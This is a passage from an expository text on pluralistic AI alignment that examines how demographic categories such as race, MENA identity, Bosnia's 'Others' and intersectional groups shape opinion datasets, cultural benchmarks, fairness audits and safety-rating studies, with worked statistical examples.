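For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the responses. Participants described their ethnicity and religion in their own words and wrote short accounts of their values. The researchers then sorted the ethnic and religious descriptions into categories and published both the categories and the original words. This dataset would therefore keep Mona's "Lebanese", and anyone who disagrees with the sorting can redo it, which Pew's public files do not allow. But because the 1,500 participants are spread over so many countries, most of the groups that anyone might define would contain few of them.

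AI laboratories have used groups mainly to decide whom to ask. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They matched the sample to the country by age, gender, income and geography, but not race, and screened for some familiarity with AI.

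Demographic categories determined who could vote. Polis, the software that ran the exercise, then sorted participants into two clusters by how they voted and scored each proposed rule by multiplying the levels of agreement in the two clusters. A rule with 90% support in one cluster and 50% in the other scores 0.45, while a rule with 70% in both scores 0.49, even though their average support is the same if the clusters are equally large. The researchers used this score in choosing rules to train a model on, so the clusters helped determine which votes counted most.

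In its 2025 collective alignment survey, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to contested prompts and explain their rankings. It compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages. Including several countries makes American opinion less dominant, but most countries have too few participants for reliable national results. Here too, group membership affected who took part, and the outcome was one set of rules for everybody.

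### What the field compares models with

The survey of the field by Wu and Bodhwani, which covers work published up to October 14, 2026, divides its 38 entries from 29 eligible papers like this:

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 |

Countries and regions have the most entries, followed by subgroups. OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA together account for five of the 38 entries, not counting papers that reuse their data. No eligible paper checked whether a model covers the range of views within a country or subgroup, so those cells are empty for Overton pluralism.

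The figures overstate how much of the field relies on such categories, because a paper was eligible only if it compared its model with real people from one of the three kinds of reference population. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed another 41 works that did not qualify, and this rule often excludes work built around values, online communities, invented personas or preference clusters. The count shows which categories researchers use when they need human answers to check against, and surveys mostly group those answers by country and demographics.

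### Which choices had reasons behind them

Most of the stated reasons for the choices along Mona's route concern measurement. Pew wants its race question to match the census so that its survey weights work. Santurkar and colleagues wanted well-tested questions. Zhao and colleagues wanted groups large enough to have a stable top answer. These are good reasons, and a laboratory that wrote its own race question would probably do worse than the Census Bureau, which has tested its wording on more than a million households.

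But none of them shows that the people in a category would recognise a shared point of view, or want a model to speak for them. The five races came from a federal standard written largely for civil rights enforcement, and the income bands and the two sexes came from Pew's files. Leaving out age, race and religion was a new decision, and the stated need for large groups does not explain it. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic attributes most defensible for defining and auditing a reference population, and weakest as a guide to what a typical member thinks. By that standard, OpinionQA's categories suit its intended use as a probe better than they suit training.

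Inherited labels are also slow to correct. Even if Pew adds a Middle Eastern or North African box, the answers Mona gave in 2021 will still be filed under "White" or "Other". Federal statisticians have published conversion factors between the 1997 and 2024 categories, which English and colleagues recommend for comparing figures over time. The factors estimate what share of people who gave one answer under the old standard would give another under the new one. They don't show which respondents would have answered differently, so researchers cannot use them to recover what Middle Eastern Americans told Pew about religion.

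## People whom no category fits

On Pew's form, Mona had to choose between "White" and "Some other race or origin", neither of which says that her parents came from Lebanon. A taxonomy can miss people in four ways:

- It may have no category for what they share. OpinionQA's twelve attributes do not include disability, so the answers of deaf Americans are in the data but nobody can pick them out.
- It may fold them into a larger group, as the 1997 federal standard does by counting Lebanese Americans as White.
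- It may put them in a residual category such as "Some Other Race".
- It may have a category for them, but researchers drop them because they are few or left a question blank. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, dropped people who leaned toward neither party.

The table shows the effect on each of Sorensen and colleagues' three kinds of pluralism.

| | Coverage (Overton) | Steering | Matching a population |
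|---|---|---|---|
| No category | A view that only they hold needs enough support in the whole population | There is no label to ask for and no group data to check | The total can be right, but nobody can measure the error for this group |
| Folded in | The larger group dilutes their view | The model gives the larger group's answer | The total can be right while the group's error stays hidden |
| Residual | Their view may qualify, but nobody can tell whose it is | The model answers for a mixture of unrelated people | The total can be right, but the "Other" figure shifts whenever its membership does |
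| Dropped | Their view may be missing from the data | The model may respond to the label, but no data show whether it is right | The total is wrong if they differ from everyone else |

Folding people into a category that doesn't fit them is the hardest problem to notice. Blank answers and a growing "Other" category show up in any summary of the data, but a Lebanese American who ticks "White" is recorded the same way as any other White respondent.

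### A small group inside a large one

Take a survey of 1,000 people about some policy. A large group has 600 members, of whom 30% are opposed. A small group has 30 members, of whom 70% are opposed. If the survey files both under one label, the merged group's opposition is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 600 + 0.70 \times 30}{630} = \frac{201}{630} \approx 31.9\%$$

Including the small group changes the merged figure by less than two percentage points. A model that matches the merged data perfectly will give members of the small group a figure of about 32% for opposition to the policy in "their" group, when the true figure is 70%. If developers train the model on each group's most common answer, it will produce arguments for the policy on behalf of people who mostly oppose it.

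Merging the groups reduces coverage more. If only the small group's 21 opponents share an objection, it has 70% support in their own group but 3.3% in the merged one.

Dropping the 30 people causes a small error in the total, which folding them into another group would not. If the remaining 370 people in the survey are evenly split, opposition is 38.6% in the whole sample and 37.6% without the small group.

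### Middle Eastern and North African Americans

*Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived* (Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores, 2022) traces the federal classification to a 1944 ruling that people from the region were white by law. Earlier immigrants had sought that status because it let them become citizens, but later activists campaigned for nearly fifty years to be taken out of the white category. Small surveys suggest that people of Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) descent are more likely than White Americans in general to be poor, rent their homes and report worse health, but official figures could not show this directly.

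The Census Bureau tested a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category in 2015, and its report recommended adding it, but in 2018 officials said the idea needed more research. The Bureau's data were not available for reanalysis, so Maghbouleh and colleagues ran the test again in summer 2021, along with an experiment on how other people see the group.

The researchers recruited three online samples. One had 421 non-Hispanic White adults, and another had 333 people who had already told the survey company Prolific that they were Middle Eastern. Prolific offered no North African option, so the researchers recruited the third sample through another company, Lucid. It had 329 people with at least one grandparent born in the Middle East or North Africa.

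In the experiment on perception, each participant classified ten invented people as MENA, White or Black. The researchers randomly varied each person's name, religion, language, occupation, skin colour and ancestry. Ancestry had the largest effect. Compared with entirely European ancestry, entirely Lebanese and Syrian ancestry raised the chance of a MENA classification by 36 percentage points among White participants and 51 points among MENA participants. Being Muslim instead of Protestant added 8 to 11 points, and occupation made no difference. White and MENA participants both associated the category with medium skin tones, but only MENA participants also associated it with light ones.

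White participants clearly recognised a MENA category when the experiment offered it. But they had to choose one of three labels, so they couldn't classify a Lebanese American as both MENA and White. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether they would see a Lebanese neighbour as something other than White if nobody offered them the MENA label.

The other experiment concerned how people describe themselves. Half the participants saw a census-style question with no MENA box, which listed Lebanese and Egyptian as examples under "White". The other half saw a version that added the box and moved those examples to it. Everyone could tick more than one. Among the 330 people in the Prolific sample who took part:

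- Without the box, 80% ticked "White", 15% "some other race" and 6% "Asian".
- With the box, 88% ticked it, including 59% who ticked nothing else and 27% who also ticked "White". Only 11% ticked "White" alone, and the share choosing "some other race" alone fell to zero.

The 80% figure is a poor measure of how many people felt White, because the form classified Lebanese and Egyptian people as "White". The 88% figure probably overstates demand for the new category, because everyone in this sample had already described themselves as Middle Eastern. Respondents in the Lucid sample, whom the researchers selected by grandparents' birthplace, gave more varied answers. That sample is the better test, and the new box also significantly reduced the share of its respondents who identified only as White.

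When the researchers combined the two MENA samples, they found large differences by generation among people who saw the new box:

| | MENA only | MENA and White | White only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 60% | 16% | 13% |
| Children of immigrants | 76% | 11% | 5% |
| Later generations | 18% | 32% | 25% |

Christians were also more likely than Muslims to choose "White" alone (25% versus 6%). People who perceived a lot of discrimination against the group were less likely to choose it. Maghbouleh and colleagues call these comparisons preliminary, because the samples were small and not representative.

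If the pattern holds, some people with MENA ancestry will remain in the White data even after a MENA box is added. A model trained on people who tick the box would learn mainly from immigrants and their children, and less from Christian families who have been in the country for generations. That may be what the label should mean under self-identification. But a user who asks for the views of "Americans of Syrian descent" is asking about ancestry, and would get an answer based on the people who chose the label.

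### Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese

Adding a category also means deciding who belongs in it. Many of the people who commented on the 2024 revision wanted the MENA category to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese. The Office of Management and Budget listed none of the three as examples, citing the 2015 test, in which most respondents who identified with these groups did not select MENA when the form offered it.

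That test is better evidence about these groups than the comments are, because it used a nationally representative sample, while the commenters chose to take part. But it shows only how people responded to a particular form. For example, a Somali respondent who does not see her nationality among the examples may conclude that the box does not apply to her. The Office of Management and Budget called for more research on how the three groups prefer to identify.

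Maghbouleh and colleagues used a wider definition that deliberately included Somalis and Sudanese. In their study, 12% of people with North African ancestry identified only as Black even when they could choose MENA, compared with 1% of those with Middle Eastern ancestry. A developer who pooled their data with federal data would be using one label for two different populations. The dispute also matters for steering. A Somali American who asks how people like her see an issue could get an answer based on "Black" data or "MENA" data, and either may include very few Somalis.

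### When the leftover box fills up

In the 2020 census, 43.5% of Hispanic respondents either gave no usable answer about their race or gave one that fit none of the named categories and were counted as "Some Other Race" alone.

A developer who sorts people by race must decide how to handle those who choose none of the named races. Suppose a survey has 1,000 respondents, 200 of them Hispanic, and the developer keeps only those who chose a named race. If Hispanic respondents chose no named race at the census rate, the developer would drop 87 of them, and the Hispanic share would fall from 20% to 12.4%. The remaining 113 would be those who see themselves as White, Black or another listed race, and their opinions may well differ from those of the 87. Reweighting could restore the Hispanic share to 20%, but it could not recover the opinions of the people who were dropped.

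Keeping "Some Other Race" as a group avoids that loss, but it is a strange group to steer a model toward. Most of its members are Hispanic, so a model trained on the category would mainly learn Hispanic opinion, though the label doesn't mention Hispanics. An Egyptian American who had ticked the same box because nothing else fitted would also be given mainly Hispanic opinion. The combined question in the 2024 standard solves most of this problem for Hispanic respondents but does little for people whose answer is still not on the list.

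### Bosnia's "Others"

In the United States, being placed in a residual category mainly affects statistics, but in Bosnia and Herzegovina it determines which offices a person may hold. The constitution, which came out of the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, names Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and calls everyone else "Others". The presidency has one member from each constituent people, and the House of Peoples, the second chamber of parliament, has five delegates from each. "Others" can vote but cannot stand for either body.

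The category includes Roma, Jews and other minorities, and also people who decline to name any ethnic group, perhaps because their parents came from different ones. The European Court of Human Rights' *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) explains that ethnicity in the former Yugoslavia depended entirely on a person's own declaration, with no test of language or religion and no need for other members of the group to agree. Bosnia's constitution sets no test either, so the rule excludes people because of what they decline to declare.

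Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, both held prominent public positions and wanted to stand for election. The court found that their exclusion had no objective and reasonable justification and amounted to discrimination. The rule was meant to stop any of the three peoples from being outvoted by the others so soon after a war. The international mediators had accepted it reluctantly. They expected it to conflict with human rights law and added a clause giving the European Convention on Human Rights priority over other law, so that the arrangement could eventually end.

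The exclusion has not ended. *The Discrimination of the "Others" in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, published by 50 Shades of Federalism, recounts that the court later ruled for a woman who identified only as a citizen and for an Albanian. It also ruled for a Bosniac and a Serb who belonged to recognised groups but lived in parts of the country where members of their own group could not stand for the presidency.

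Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser from Sarajevo, brought a different complaint. Voters in his part of the country can choose a Bosniac or a Croat member of the presidency, and he argued that ethnic and territorial rules kept him from voting for the candidates he preferred. In *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2023), a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed that nobody should have to vote only along prescribed ethnic lines. The court's Grand Chamber declared the case inadmissible in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025). It found that he had not shown that the rules harmed him directly enough as a voter, and that his complaint was a general criticism of the constitution. It also found that he had abused the process, partly by making unfounded accusations against the court's president.

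The later ruling did not overturn *Sejdić and Finci*, because that case concerned the right to stand for office. The later ruling also shows what can happen to self-identification once a category carries legal consequences. Kovačević considered his ethnicity irrelevant and did not state it. The government then produced a city council web page listing him as a Croat, an entry he had since asked the council to remove, and the court counted this against him as deceptive.

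In February 2026 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Zlatan Begić, who does not declare an ethnic affiliation. He was a member of the House of Representatives, which has no ethnic requirement for election. Two colleagues nominated him for chair or deputy chair, but the house never voted on the nomination because those posts also go to one Bosniac, one Croat and one Serb. *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026) again found discrimination and noted that the constitutional provisions remained unamended. A companion case, *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina (No. 2)* (2026), reached the same conclusion about the presidency of the Federation, one of the country's two main parts.

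"Others" is both a residual category and a political status. Its members don't share a language, religion or ancestry, but the same rule excludes them all. They made up 7.9% of the population in the 1991 census and 3.7% in 2013. War and emigration could explain much of that fall. The rule also gives people a reason to declare themselves members of a constituent people, but the totals don't show how many did so.

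A developer who trained a model on Bosnian opinion by ethnicity would find about 37 "Others" in a survey of 1,000 and might drop them as too few. That would remove the people with the most direct stake in any question about the constitution. Adding categories for Roma and Jews would help some of them, but not someone who writes "citizen", because that answer is itself an opinion about the categories. Inferring that person's ethnicity from their surname would override their answer. The developer would need to record "declines to declare" separately from the minorities that "Others" also covers.

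### What cultural benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have categories too. In *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 105 text datasets for testing how well models handle different cultures, 74 of them from 2024 or later. They called a dataset "majority-focused" if it rewards a model for giving a culture's dominant answer and "diversity-aware" if it also accounts for variation within the culture. They found that 102 of the 105 were majority-focused. The three exceptions, GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench and the Korean test KorNAT, all concern emotions and values. No dataset on food, clothing or family relationships was diversity-aware.

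If a test of Singaporean food accepted only widely known dishes, for example, a model could score well while knowing little about what Malay or Indian Singaporeans eat. Only six of the 105 datasets covered Singapore, and none of those six defined groups by ethnicity, gender or social class.

The 97.1% figure reflects how datasets are scored more than which people are missing from them. Wu, Chin and colleagues classified each dataset by its metric, so a test with one correct answer per question counts as majority-focused even if it covers a small minority. GlobalOpinionQA counts as diversity-aware because it compares whole distributions of answers, although its figures are only national. Some questions, such as the date of a public holiday, need only one correct answer.

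The review's figures on groups bear more directly on omission. Region defined the groups in 80 of the 105 datasets and language in 61, compared with 8 for religion and 7 for ethnicity. (The review gives the regional figure as 37.9%, which is region's share of all the group labels assigned. As a share of datasets it is 76%.)

Grouping by country works especially badly for peoples without a state. Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and are a minority in all four. A dataset with only national totals counts them as part of a larger population in each country, so adding up the four totals would not reveal Kurdish opinion. If pollsters skip one of the countries, the Kurds there are missing from the data. Wu and Bodhwani note that linguistic and religious communities may also cross national borders. Some datasets use even broader groups. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) points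 out that *SEAExam* puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label.

Tests of language models on a named stateless people are hard to find, so the size of the resulting error is unknown. Adding an ethnic label would not always correct it. Posner found that Chewas in Malawi and Zambia differ in their politics, and the same may be true of Kurds in Turkey and Iraq, so a dataset would need to record both ethnicity and country.

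### Audits with missing labels

Fairness auditors check whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and often recommend a way to reduce the gap. They need to know who belongs to which group, but many organisations never collected that information, and some people decline to give it.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested whether fairness audits still recommend the same method when demographic labels are missing. Each audit chose among five ways of training or adjusting a model that predicts outcomes such as income and employment from American Community Survey records. Tomar hid the race and sex labels of between 20% and 100% of people and compared each audit's choice with the one it had made with complete labels. In some runs, Tomar hid labels more often for people outside the largest group.

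With labels missing, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar reran audits with complete labels and a different random seed, it changed in 53.8%. The recommendations were so unstable that most of the changes could not be blamed on missing labels. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, since a new seed also changed which records the audit sampled.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Tomar hid labels only while training and adjusting the models and kept the complete labels for measuring the results. An organisation with missing labels has no complete set to check against, so it may not be able to tell which groups a model harms. With no labels at all, some of the methods became identical to ordinary training, so the audit had fewer distinct options to choose from.

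Even the complete labels left people out. The audits ignored any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data, so the "worst-off group" was only the worst-off among those large enough to measure. The survey's race variable also followed the 1997 standard, which counts Lebanese and Iranian Americans as White. If a model made unusually many mistakes about them, the results for the much larger White group would hide those mistakes. Tomar recommends that an audit publish the variation between ordinary reruns beside its results, which would help readers judge instability but would not reveal a group that the labels never identified.

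### When an omission matters

No taxonomy can have a separate category for every group. Maghbouleh and colleagues count 19 nationalities and 11 ethnicities in the Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) population alone, and a survey that reported each one separately would have only a handful of people in most of them. So it isn't enough to object that a taxonomy leaves someone out.

For opinion data, a developer can compare the error from merging a small group with others against the sampling error from estimating it separately. In the earlier example, the merged figure was wrong about the small group by 38 percentage points. A separate estimate from its 30 members would typically miss by about 8 points, so separating them is clearly better. If 40% of the small group had been opposed, the merged figure would have missed by 9.5 points and a separate estimate by about 9, so separating the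 group would gain almost nothing on that question. It might still be worthwhile over many surveys, because more data reduces sampling error but not the error from merging.

This comparison requires some evidence about the small group, which developers cannot get from a taxonomy that folds it into a larger one. They can get it from a one-off survey that recruits extra members of the group, or from written answers kept from an earlier survey. A large residual category, or many blank answers in one part of the population, is a good reason to look for this evidence.

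Whether folding a group into a larger category does harm also depends on how the data are used. It does no harm to a national total if the population weights are correct, but it does when developers use a model to represent the group's views, or when auditors use the same categories to look for discrimination. The wishes of the people concerned matter too. Some Middle Eastern and North African Americans fear that a separate census category would help the government watch them. Leaving out the category can protect them, and a developer should not undo that protection by guessing their ancestry.

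Size and difference of opinion can't be the only tests of whether a group matters in a dataset. In a dataset about Bosnian politics, "Others" would matter even if they were very few and their average answer matched everyone else's, because the law gives them fewer rights.

Where the data really are too thin, a model can still avoid presenting one group's answer as another's. If a user asks what Somali Americans think about a policy, it could explain that its survey data have no separate figure for them, then give the figure for a broader category and name that category.

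## People who belong to several categories at once

Even when a form lists the right categories, comparing one category at a time can hide how people who belong to two of them fare. An auditor who compares women with men, then Black people with white people, may find no gap either time, even though Black women fare much worse than everybody else. People who share two or more attributes, such as Black women under 30, form an intersectional cell. The name comes from intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for how race, sex and other attributes combine in people's lives, with effects that are partly missed when each attribute is studied separately.

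### Five women against General Motors

*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) developed the idea of intersectionality from employment cases. In DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, five Black women argued that the company's seniority system prolonged the effects of past discrimination. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off its newest workers in a recession.

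The court told the women they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women, all of them white, before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case against the company. They resisted because their claim was not purely about race. The judge also worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

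An invented employer with 1,000 applicants shows how the harm can disappear:

| Hired | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 120 of 450 (27%) | 120 of 350 (34%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Black | 60 of 150 (40%) | 0 of 50 (0%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All | 180 of 600 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

An employer can hire 30% of Black applicants and 30% of white ones, 30% of women and 30% of men, and still hire no Black women. In the same way, a chatbot's answer can be acceptable to 30% of each of these groups but to no Black women.

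Other courts accepted that the law protects Black women as a distinct group, but Crenshaw shows that this recognition was not enough. In Moore v. Hughes Helicopter, the plaintiff had figures showing a large gap between men and women in supervisory jobs. Because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the court would not let her represent all women, and she had to rely on figures for Black women alone. There were so few of them that promoting two would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level, and the court found no proof of discrimination. A developer who checks every combination of categories soon has the same problem with small numbers.

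### Counting the cells

The 2024 federal standard has seven boxes, and a person can tick one or more, which gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible combinations. Splitting each combination by two sexes and four age bands gives 127 × 2 × 4 = 1,016 groups, and adding six levels of education would give 6,096.

If the 9,750 adults in Pew's survey about school phones were spread evenly over the 1,016 cells, each would hold fewer than ten people. In practice a few cells would hold thousands and most would be empty or nearly so. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is

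$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 30 people from a group split evenly on a policy, the margin of error is about ±18 percentage points, so the whole group could lean two to one for or against it. Reducing the margin to ±5 points takes 385 people. Getting that many for every combination of categories would take about 391,000 respondents, and more if some belonged to combinations that already had enough.

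### DIVE, an image study with thirty equal cells

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, avoided the problem by using fewer cells and recruiting for each separately. Their dataset, DIVE, concerns text-to-image models. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, crossed two genders, three age groups (Gen Z, Millennials, and Gen X and older) and five ethnic groups (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian) to get 30 cells. They recruited 23 to 25 people per cell through the survey company Prolific. After checks on attention and effort, 637 raters remained, or about 21 per cell.

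The raters judged 1,000 pairs of prompts and images from a public challenge in which people tried to get harmful images from innocent-looking prompts. The researchers preferred pairs on which trained safety raters had disagreed. They chose 450 pairs for possible bias, 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence. Each rater gave about 50 pairs two scores from 0 to 4, one for how harmful the pair was to them and one for how harmful they thought others would find it.

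Women rated the images as more harmful to themselves than men did (1.08 against 0.85 on average), and Black raters more than White raters (1.20 against 0.77). The three age groups were almost identical. But averages can match while people disagree about which images are harmful, so the researchers also computed a Group Association Index:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement among members of the group}}{\text{agreement between members and outsiders}}$$

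The agreement measures in the formula are 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. An index above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

| Raters | Agreement within | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Black | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Gen Z Black | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Millennial Black | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
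| Gen X Black | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| Gen X Latinx | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

When raters are grouped only by age, Gen Z raters appear to have almost nothing distinctive in common, and when they are grouped only by ethnicity, there is a modest effect for Black raters. Grouping by both shows that most of that effect is among younger Black raters. Gen X Latinx raters agree with people outside their group more than with each other, so in their case combining the categories produces a group with less in common.

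The results from Rastogi and colleagues give only limited support to their conclusion that combined groups are more cohesive than broad ones. They computed the index for 31 combinations of two attributes, and only the two younger Black groups stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. The average index for combinations of age and ethnicity is about 1.05, compared with 1.04 for ethnicity alone. They give no index for the 30 three-way cells they recruited. The figure of 1.38 comes from roughly 40 people, all of whom had some education beyond high school and were willing to look at disturbing images. Agreement of 0.33 is also low. Young Black raters disagreed about many images, so a single "Gen Z Black" verdict would misrepresent many of those raters.

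The study does give good evidence that the make-up of a small panel can change a safety decision. The researchers repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, as a company with a limited budget might. Of the 450 bias images, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel passed. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found in raters' written comments that Black, East Asian and White women raised broadly similar concerns, so groups that score images differently do not necessarily have different reasons.

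The cells also depend on Prolific's list of ethnicities. To fill "East Asian", the researchers recruited people who had chosen either "East Asian" or "Middle Eastern", so a Lebanese rater counts as East Asian. That mixture may partly explain why the group's index is below 1. Because the cells are equal in size, a majority vote of DIVE's raters gives each cell equal weight, whatever its share of the population.

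### Do combinations add anything?

Ratings are hard to analyse because a single strict rater supplies dozens of them, and a shocking conversation gets low marks from everyone. Multilevel models, long used in social science, account for this by giving each rater and each conversation its own adjustment before estimating the effect of race or gender. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) uses a Bayesian version, which reports a range of plausible values for each effect. Its data cover 252 raters in the United States and India and 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot.

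In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. Of the raters, 36% of the 25 who were White and 70% of the 23 who were Black called this unsafe. The gap is probably real, but with so few raters it could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 61 percentage points.

Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself with the other attributes held constant, but their combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, while East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were roughly half those of White men. These differences would have cancelled out in a single average for "Asian women".

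Even so, Homan and colleagues report that the model's predictive power was roughly the same with and without the combined terms. Adding them moved its score for predicting ratings it had not seen from −47,374 to −47,349, where closer to zero is better. Some of the most striking effects also come from tiny groups. There were 24 East Asian raters of any gender and 10 Indigenous raters. Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as comparable White raters to call content unsafe, but the 95% range runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference.

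Later work has also mostly found that effects specific to combinations of categories are hard to detect but sometimes present. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted multilevel models to eight safety datasets, including DIVE, to test whether the effects of age, gender and ethnicity depend on the rater's region. Allowing for this improved the fit in one dataset. That dataset had the most ratings and was the only one to balance age and gender within each region, so similar effects in the other seven may have gone undetected. In DIVE, the three demographic attributes together accounted for about 9% of the differences between raters.

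*Who and What?* (2026) reports four combined effects, including effects of age and of economic status specific to annotators from Egypt. It also reports a pattern that held in one half of the annotators but not the other, which is a good reason to distrust any combined effect that nobody has replicated.

Some studies could not find such effects because their models do not include them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports how 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 chatbots. The analysis gives each chatbot a general score, then adds separate adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. Age mattered most, moving a chatbot's rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. But the model has no term for being both young and Black, so it treats a young Black rater's taste as the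 young adjustment plus the Black adjustment, even if young Black raters' choices did not fit that sum.

### Adding up identities

Estimating a combined group's opinion by adding up each category's difference from the average would be harmless if real opinions combined the same way. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested this on 15 Pew surveys from 2017 to 2021. Suppose 50% of all respondents support a policy, compared with 54% of women and 58% of Black respondents. Women are 4 points above the average and Black respondents 8, so addition predicts 62% for Black women. The paper found that real combined groups come very close to such sums and, on average, are no further from the national figure than addition predicts.

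Rennard and Xypolopoulos say their result doesn't contradict Crenshaw's statement that intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", because they measured answers to multiple-choice questions and Crenshaw was writing about how institutions treat people. The hiring table supports their explanation. Black applicants and women are each hired at the average rate of 30%, so addition predicts the same rate for Black women, but the actual rate is zero. Their result also doesn't conflict with DIVE's index, which concerns how much a group's members agree, because two groups can have the same average opinion and very different amounts of disagreement.

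Language models don't add attributes together this way. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked eight of them to answer as people with one, two or three attributes, and compared the errors. If a model used both parts of "Black Republican", its errors should combine those it makes about Black people with those it makes about Republicans. In 75% to 82% of cases, one attribute alone explained the errors better than the two together. Noise can produce this result by chance, so the figures need a baseline. GPT-4o-mini's figure was 78%, compared with 40% for artificial data that were perfectly additive and 84% for artificial data in which one attribute had no effect.

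The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better, at 79% and 78%, and explicitly telling models to use both identities did not help. The attributes the models dropped too often were race and religion, the two strongest influences on real answers, so someone who asks for the view of a young Black woman may well get the view of a young woman.

Fixing how the models add groups together would not by itself make their answers accurate, because the models were already wrong about single groups. Adding GPT-4o-mini's own single-group answers gave estimates slightly further from the real figures than its direct answers were. Estimates made by adding Pew's real single-group figures were off by only about 6 percentage points, a quarter of the model's error. A developer who wants the opinions of a small combined group in the United States can currently estimate them better from two columns of an ordinary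 survey table than from a detailed persona.

### Partial pooling, step by step

Partial pooling is a compromise between addition, which ignores the answers of the few people in the cell who took the survey, and relying on those answers alone. Statisticians routinely use it to estimate opinion in small places and groups.

Suppose a survey finds that 50% of all respondents support a policy, including 54% of women, 58% of Black respondents and 53% of people under 30. Of the 30 Black women under 30 in the survey, 24 (80%) support it.

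1. The cell's own figure is 24 out of 30, or 80%.
2. The parent groups predict 50 + 4 + 8 + 3 = 65%.
3. With 30 people and a true share near 65%, chance alone typically moves the cell's own figure by about 8.7 points.
4. The statistician checks how far cells across the whole survey really stray from their predictions, after allowing for chance. Say it is typically 5 points.
5. The weight on the cell's own figure is the squared real variation divided by the total, 5² / (5² + 8.7²), or about 0.25.
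6. The estimate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 65%, or about 69%.

The weight depends on the amount of evidence. If the cell had 300 women and the same 80%, the weight would rise to 0.77 and the estimate to about 77%. With three women, the estimate would stay close to 65%. Homan and colleagues pooled individual raters and conversations this way, but they did not pool the raters' combinations of race and gender. Petrova and colleagues pooled age, ethnic and political groups.

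One objection to partial pooling is that it makes unusual minorities look ordinary, when pluralistic alignment is supposed to preserve their differences. If 80% of young Black women support the policy, surveys that include 30 of them would produce pooled estimates averaging 69%. Estimates from those 30 responses alone would typically miss by 7 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The pooled estimates would miss by about 11 points, nearly always toward everyone else's views.

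Defenders of pooling can answer that a developer with only 30 responses doesn't know the true figure is 80%. If cells usually lie within 5 points of their predictions, most samples showing 80% come from cells whose real figure is lower, and a developer who believed every surprising result would see many distinctive minorities that don't exist. Under the assumptions above, pooled estimates typically miss by 4.3 points across all cells, half the error of the raw figures. The method also uses the data to set how far to move each estimate toward its prediction. If cells turn out to differ from their predictions by 10 points instead of 5, the weight on the women's own answers more than doubles.

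The defence of pooling holds for the average cell, but not for a cell that really is an exception. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's finding supports the usual choice of prediction, but they tested it on combined groups with at least 100 respondents, so the evidence is weakest for the smallest cells, which pooling changes most. A sensible practice would be to publish the raw figure and the number of respondents beside the pooled estimate, and to recruit more people wherever the raw and pooled figures are far apart.

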